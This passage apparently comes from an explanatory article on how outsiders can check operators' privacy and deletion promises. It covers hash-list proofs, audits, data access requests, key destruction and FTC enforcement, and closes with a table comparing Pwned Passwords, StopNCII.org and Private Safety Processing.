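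A user who thinks a block was wrong can give the record of the exchange to anyone, such as a judge or journalist, who can verify it without access to the list. Separate auditors with access to the entries can examine the rest. The protocols use cryptographic hashes to make it impractical to create false matches on purpose, so they would miss an edited copy of an abuse image. The researchers work for Google but take no position on whether anyone should adopt the protocols.

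Auditors need to examine the matching function as well as the list of hashes, because the function can have a hidden second purpose. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) examines image-matching software that could also secretly perform facial recognition. Auditors would not find this by checking every hash on the list.

### Checking deletion

Nobody can prove from outside that an operator has kept no copy. Access requests, audits and destroyed keys all provide some evidence.

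People in the EU and the UK can ask an operator for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A tester can type an invented phrase into a chatbot, delete the chat, wait until the promised period has passed, and then request a copy of their data. If the copy includes the phrase, the operator has broken its promise. The phrase's absence is only weak evidence of deletion, because the operator may have searched its main system but not older ones, such as the one that held Tea's early identity photos. A request can also require more identification than the tool collected, as it would for StopNCII.org's anonymous cases.

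An auditor can look inside the systems, but a buyer should check what the audit covered. Apple commissioned an audit of the controls over Private Cloud Compute's provisioning system, and the report gives "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments. This is evidence about procedures during a certain period, not confirmation that any given request was deleted. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Meta's system for WhatsApp, working mainly from copies of the source code taken when the review began. It describes its review as "best effort" and limited in time, and warns that no such review could be exhaustive. For deletion, the most useful audit would start from the operator's storage bills, because they may list systems that its engineers have forgotten.

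Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups and forgotten copies. Customers have to trust that the operator kept no duplicate key, unless they control the only key and can destroy it themselves. OpenAI is developing such an option for Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI would store the content but its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys. Destroying a key doesn't erase text that somebody copied while it was readable, but it is still by far the strongest of the three checks.

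Regulators can demand internal records that customers never see. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, the company had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete them, along with the facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Recording the app's traffic could not have shown whether the company had deleted the photos, because they had left the phone legitimately long before.

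Enforcement is slow, though. The FTC announced its case against Avast about four years after the sale of browsing data ended. The threat of a case also works best when promises are precise. A regulator can hold an operator to "We delete your photos within 30 days, and backups within 42," but hardly to "we take your privacy seriously."

The table applies these tests to three of the tools described earlier.

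| Test | Pwned Passwords | StopNCII.org | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the traffic | Five characters of the hash should leave the device, once per password | Hashes should leave the device, and the picture should not | Of little use, because OpenAI has to receive the prompt to answer it |
| Read the code | Easy with a short open client such as Çapan's | Possible in the browser, but a website can change its code between visits | OpenAI's documents explain the design but can't confirm what runs |
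| Check a proof or a key | Not needed if the user downloads the collection and searches it locally | A Merkle proof could show victims that their hash is on the list | The customer's own key protects stored copies, but only attestation could cover the processing |
| Check deletion | Outsiders can't check the service's logs | The person can withdraw a case but can't see whether every platform deletes the hashes | The customer can look in its own storage, but not at OpenAI's index |
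| Take the operator's word | That it keeps at most temporary system logs, as Hunt said in 2018 | That it doesn't link network addresses to cases | That staff receive only the type and severity of an alert |
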